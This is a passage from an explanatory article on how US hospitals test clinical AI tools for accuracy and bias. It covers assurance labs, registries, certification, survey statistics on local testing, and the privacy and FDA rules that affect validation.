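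Fierce Healthcare reports that about 80 people from the coalition's member organisations met in October 2024 and were still asking who would pay for the tests and how poorer hospitals would see the results. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

Anderson says the idea collapsed early in 2025, after hospitals said they cared less about testing tools before buying them than about keeping track of the tools they already had. He now calls the laboratories a misstep.

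A much smaller service survived. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms, marking pivot point for health AI* reports that the company BeeKeeperAI offers to test heart failure models on records from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta, inside a secure system that keeps the model and the records apart. The model's vendor pays for the test and decides whether to publish the results. The service cannot test a tool on the records of a hospital that is considering buying it.

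No vendor had a model in the queue when the service was announced. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive, Michael Blum, explained that some companies had only just begun selling their product, and another validation "could create waves for them". The basic weakness of voluntary testing is that a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to avoid it.

In October 2025 the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, attacked the coalition in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that they would not "force taxpayers to fund assurance labs" and that big technology companies were using the coalition against smaller rivals. Microsoft and Amazon then left the coalition. By February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare, it was asking its partner companies to stop calling themselves certified.

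Narrower versions of the idea continue. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for tools that predict heart disease and related conditions. Hughes (2026) reports in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* that some states are setting up sandboxes, supervised schemes for trying out health AI, while federal regulation stalls. Anderson says in the article that the industry's biggest obstacle is proving that the tools work.

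### A registry and a certificate

The American College of Radiology has a more modest arrangement, in which hospitals do the testing and the College collects their results. Awais and Rehman describe its three parts. AI-LAB is software that lets a department evaluate a model on its own images. Assess-AI is a registry that tracks how tools perform in routine use. ARCH-AI recognises departments that follow quality rules for buying, using and monitoring imaging AI.

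The registry is the part that could expose the vendor's false 90%, because it collects results for the same tool from many hospitals. But no registry can arrange an expert panel for every scan, so its reference standard has to be largely the radiologist's report. If the tool misses three of 30 clots and the radiologist misses two of the same three, the reports contain 28 clots, of which the tool found 27. Its sensitivity then appears to be 96% when it is really 90%. The error gets worse if radiologists see the tool's output first and trust it.

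The Joint Commission, whose accreditation most American hospitals rely on to take part in Medicare, issued its voluntary guidance with CHAI in 2025. Besides giving advice on contracts and privacy, they ask hospitals to find out how a vendor tested its tool, monitor the tool's quality in use, and report AI safety problems confidentially. The Joint Commission has since added a certificate, which should suit everyone from major health systems to small rural clinics, according to *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026). *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reported the first award in August 2026, to a large health system in New Jersey.

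A certificate of this kind can show that a hospital has a committee, a policy and someone responsible, but patients can't learn from it how accurate any tool is there. If the Joint Commission made local testing a condition of ordinary accreditation, though, few hospitals could ignore the requirement.

### How many hospitals test their tools

A study in *Health Affairs* analysed 2,425 hospitals' responses to a 2023 survey. *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of them used predictive models, such as sepsis scores. Of the hospitals that did, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

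*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal brief on the same survey and the next year's, gives higher figures. In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% had tested at least some for bias. The shares that had tested most or all of their models were 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, up from 63% and 44% in 2023. The *Health Affairs* percentages match this stricter count.

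| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Tested most or all models for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Records software from the market leader | 80% | 64% |
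| Records software from another vendor | 52% | 45% |

Accuracy testing varies far more with system membership than with hospital size. The gap is 35 percentage points between system members and independent hospitals, and nine between the largest hospitals and the smallest. The gap between system members and independent hospitals widened from 2023 to 2024, as the share testing for accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals.

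Independent hospitals are also less likely to use predictive AI (37%, against 86% of system members). Combining the two sets of figures shows that about 22% of all independent hospitals and 21% of all system members were using predictive AI that they had mostly not tested, or could not say they had tested. Patients are therefore about as likely to meet an untested tool at either kind of hospital, but when a patient meets a predictive tool at an independent hospital, it is more likely than not to be untested.

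These figures probably overstate how much testing hospitals do. The survey asked whether they had evaluated models with data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent had tested the tool at a flagship hospital in another city. A tool can work much better at one hospital than at another in the same network, as happened with the first Epic sepsis model. The survey also did not define "evaluated", so a check of 20 cases would have counted. However, only about 3% of hospitals said they had tested none of their models for accuracy, while 15% said they did not know. At the hospitals that did not know, someone else may have tested the models, but a test that the head of IT does not know about is unlikely to have much influence.

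*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI in the 2025 survey round. Generative AI, mostly software that drafts notes from recorded conversations, was used by 77% of hospitals, more than double the 2024 rate. The paper does not report how many hospitals test these tools, and the 2024 survey's questions on testing covered only predictive models. The most recent national figures on testing therefore predate most of the generative AI now in hospitals.

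A survey published in August 2026 by UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, and the firm KLAS Research found that 92% of health systems evaluate outside AI tools before using them. The survey reached only a little more than two dozen leaders, and with 25 respondents the 95% confidence interval would run from 75% to 98%. The health systems' methods ranged from formal protocols to informal pilots, and only 44% had a dedicated place to run tests. UPMC has a platform for testing tools on de-identified records, but few independent hospitals could build one.

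### Why hospitals skip the test

Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons the *Health Affairs* team suggested for hospitals not testing, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward, an underestimate of the possible harm, and the impression that nobody requires it. The team found more local testing at hospitals that had high profit margins or had built their own models, as Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* also reports. Patients need nearly the reverse, because a hospital that bought a model knows less about how it will behave than one that built a model and has already seen it run on its own records.

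Privacy law is missing from that list, and for a test inside one hospital it should be.

### What the law allows

HIPAA lets a hospital use its own identifiable records for "health care operations", which include assessing and improving the quality of care. Checking a tool that the hospital uses or plans to use normally counts as such an operation, so it needs no permission from patients. A vendor working under contract cannot use identifiable records for its own purposes, such as training its next product.

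Sharing records between hospitals is harder. A hospital can generally give another one identifiable records for a quality check only if both have a relationship with the patient, so twenty hospitals with different patients cannot pool full records that way. They could pool a "limited data set", which drops names and street addresses but keeps dates, under an agreement on how each may use it. They could also de-identify the records, and the standard method for this removes 18 kinds of identifier, including every date more exact than a year. A sepsis test needs precise timing, which the hospitals can preserve by recording hours since arrival instead of dates.

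Ethics review depends on whether the test counts as research, which federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A hospital testing a tool to decide whether to switch it on is usually doing quality improvement, which needs no approval from an ethics board. Publishing the result doesn't by itself make the test research. A study designed to inform other hospitals, like the four-system test of Epic's second sepsis model, normally counts as research. Boards can waive consent for such studies of past records when the risk is low and asking thousands of people is impractical. The FDA has its own review rules for studies of devices it has not yet approved.

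The line is reasonable, but it makes tests easiest to run when their results are meant to stay inside the hospital, so other hospitals never see those results.

Skipping review also leaves it unclear who should decide whether doctors see any alerts during a silent run. The hospital hides the alerts on purpose, but one may correctly flag a clot that the doctors have missed. Showing every alert would defeat the test and expose patients to false alarms from an unchecked tool. A workable compromise is to have a doctor outside the treating team review the most serious flags at the end of each day. This slightly distorts the comparison because some patients will be treated sooner, but it's hard to defend leaving a warning about a dangerous clot unread for six months.

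### Bias and the FDA

In 2024, HHS issued an anti-discrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. This covers most sepsis models, because they use age. The rule doesn't require statistical tests, and hospitals don't have to search for tools without such inputs, even though an X-ray model that never receives a patient's race can still work worse for some groups.

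Another HHS rule required developers of certified record software to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping that requirement.

The FDA reviews AI tools that count as medical devices, including most imaging software, but many predictive models built into record systems have never gone through FDA review. The agency does not require hospitals to validate an approved tool locally. Robert Califf, its commissioner under President Biden, thought hospitals should. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) quotes him saying that anyone who wants to know whether their AI works has to validate it "in the situation in which it's being used".

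His successors have kept some interest in the subject. Discoveries in Health Policy (2025), a policy blog, describes an FDA request for comments, due by 1 December 2025, on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect when that performance drifts. The rules for generative AI are even less settled, and the American Hospital Association's *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026) shows that hospitals were still lobbying over them in October.

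A change the FDA announced in December 2025 could matter more for records that cannot be shared. The agency said it would no longer always require identifiable data on individual patients when a company supports a device application with evidence from routine care. Companies had seen that requirement as a barrier to using large collections of hospital records. A vendor might now be able to submit results from many hospitals without submitting the records. The FDA would then have to judge a score without being able to examine the underlying cases, as the FeTS organisers did.

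### Protecting records and protecting patients

A hospital that refuses to share records protects its patients' privacy. But if it still uses the AI tool, it is in effect experimenting on them without recording the results, and the tool may work badly on people like them. Privacy breaches usually come to light eventually, and the law assigns blame for them, but nobody counts the patients harmed by the tool.

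The same patients often face both dangers. Paige Nong, who led the *Health Affairs* study, says that rural and other poorly funded hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that may suit a population unlike their own. People in small towns are the easiest to recognise in a supposedly anonymous file. Some hospitals in deprived areas have no predictive models, so their patients miss any benefit from good ones.

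Hospitals have serious privacy reasons not to send patient records out. Patients gave their information to get treatment, a hospital cannot call back a leaked record, and patients who stop trusting the hospital may tell their doctors less. These reasons mostly don't apply when a hospital tests a tool on its own computers, so a hospital that blames privacy for having done no test at all is usually giving the wrong reason.

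The conflict is real for the hospital with 30 cases, which cannot learn much on its own. Sharing counts of hits and misses would usually be enough, at very little risk. An exception is when a tool seems to fail in one ethnic group and someone has to look at the scans to find out why. Sharing coded records with a trusted analyst then seems justified if the hospital has told its patients and the contract forbids any other use, since the people most likely to benefit are those the tool is failing.

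A hospital that can neither test a tool itself nor use a shared laboratory can still decline the tool, or use it only as a second check on a doctor's reading. Either choice could deprive patients of some of a good tool's benefit. The *Health Affairs* team would rather give these hospitals money and technical help. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could pay for rural hospitals to build their capacity to use AI. It would be a mistake to spend all of that money on buying tools and none on testing them.
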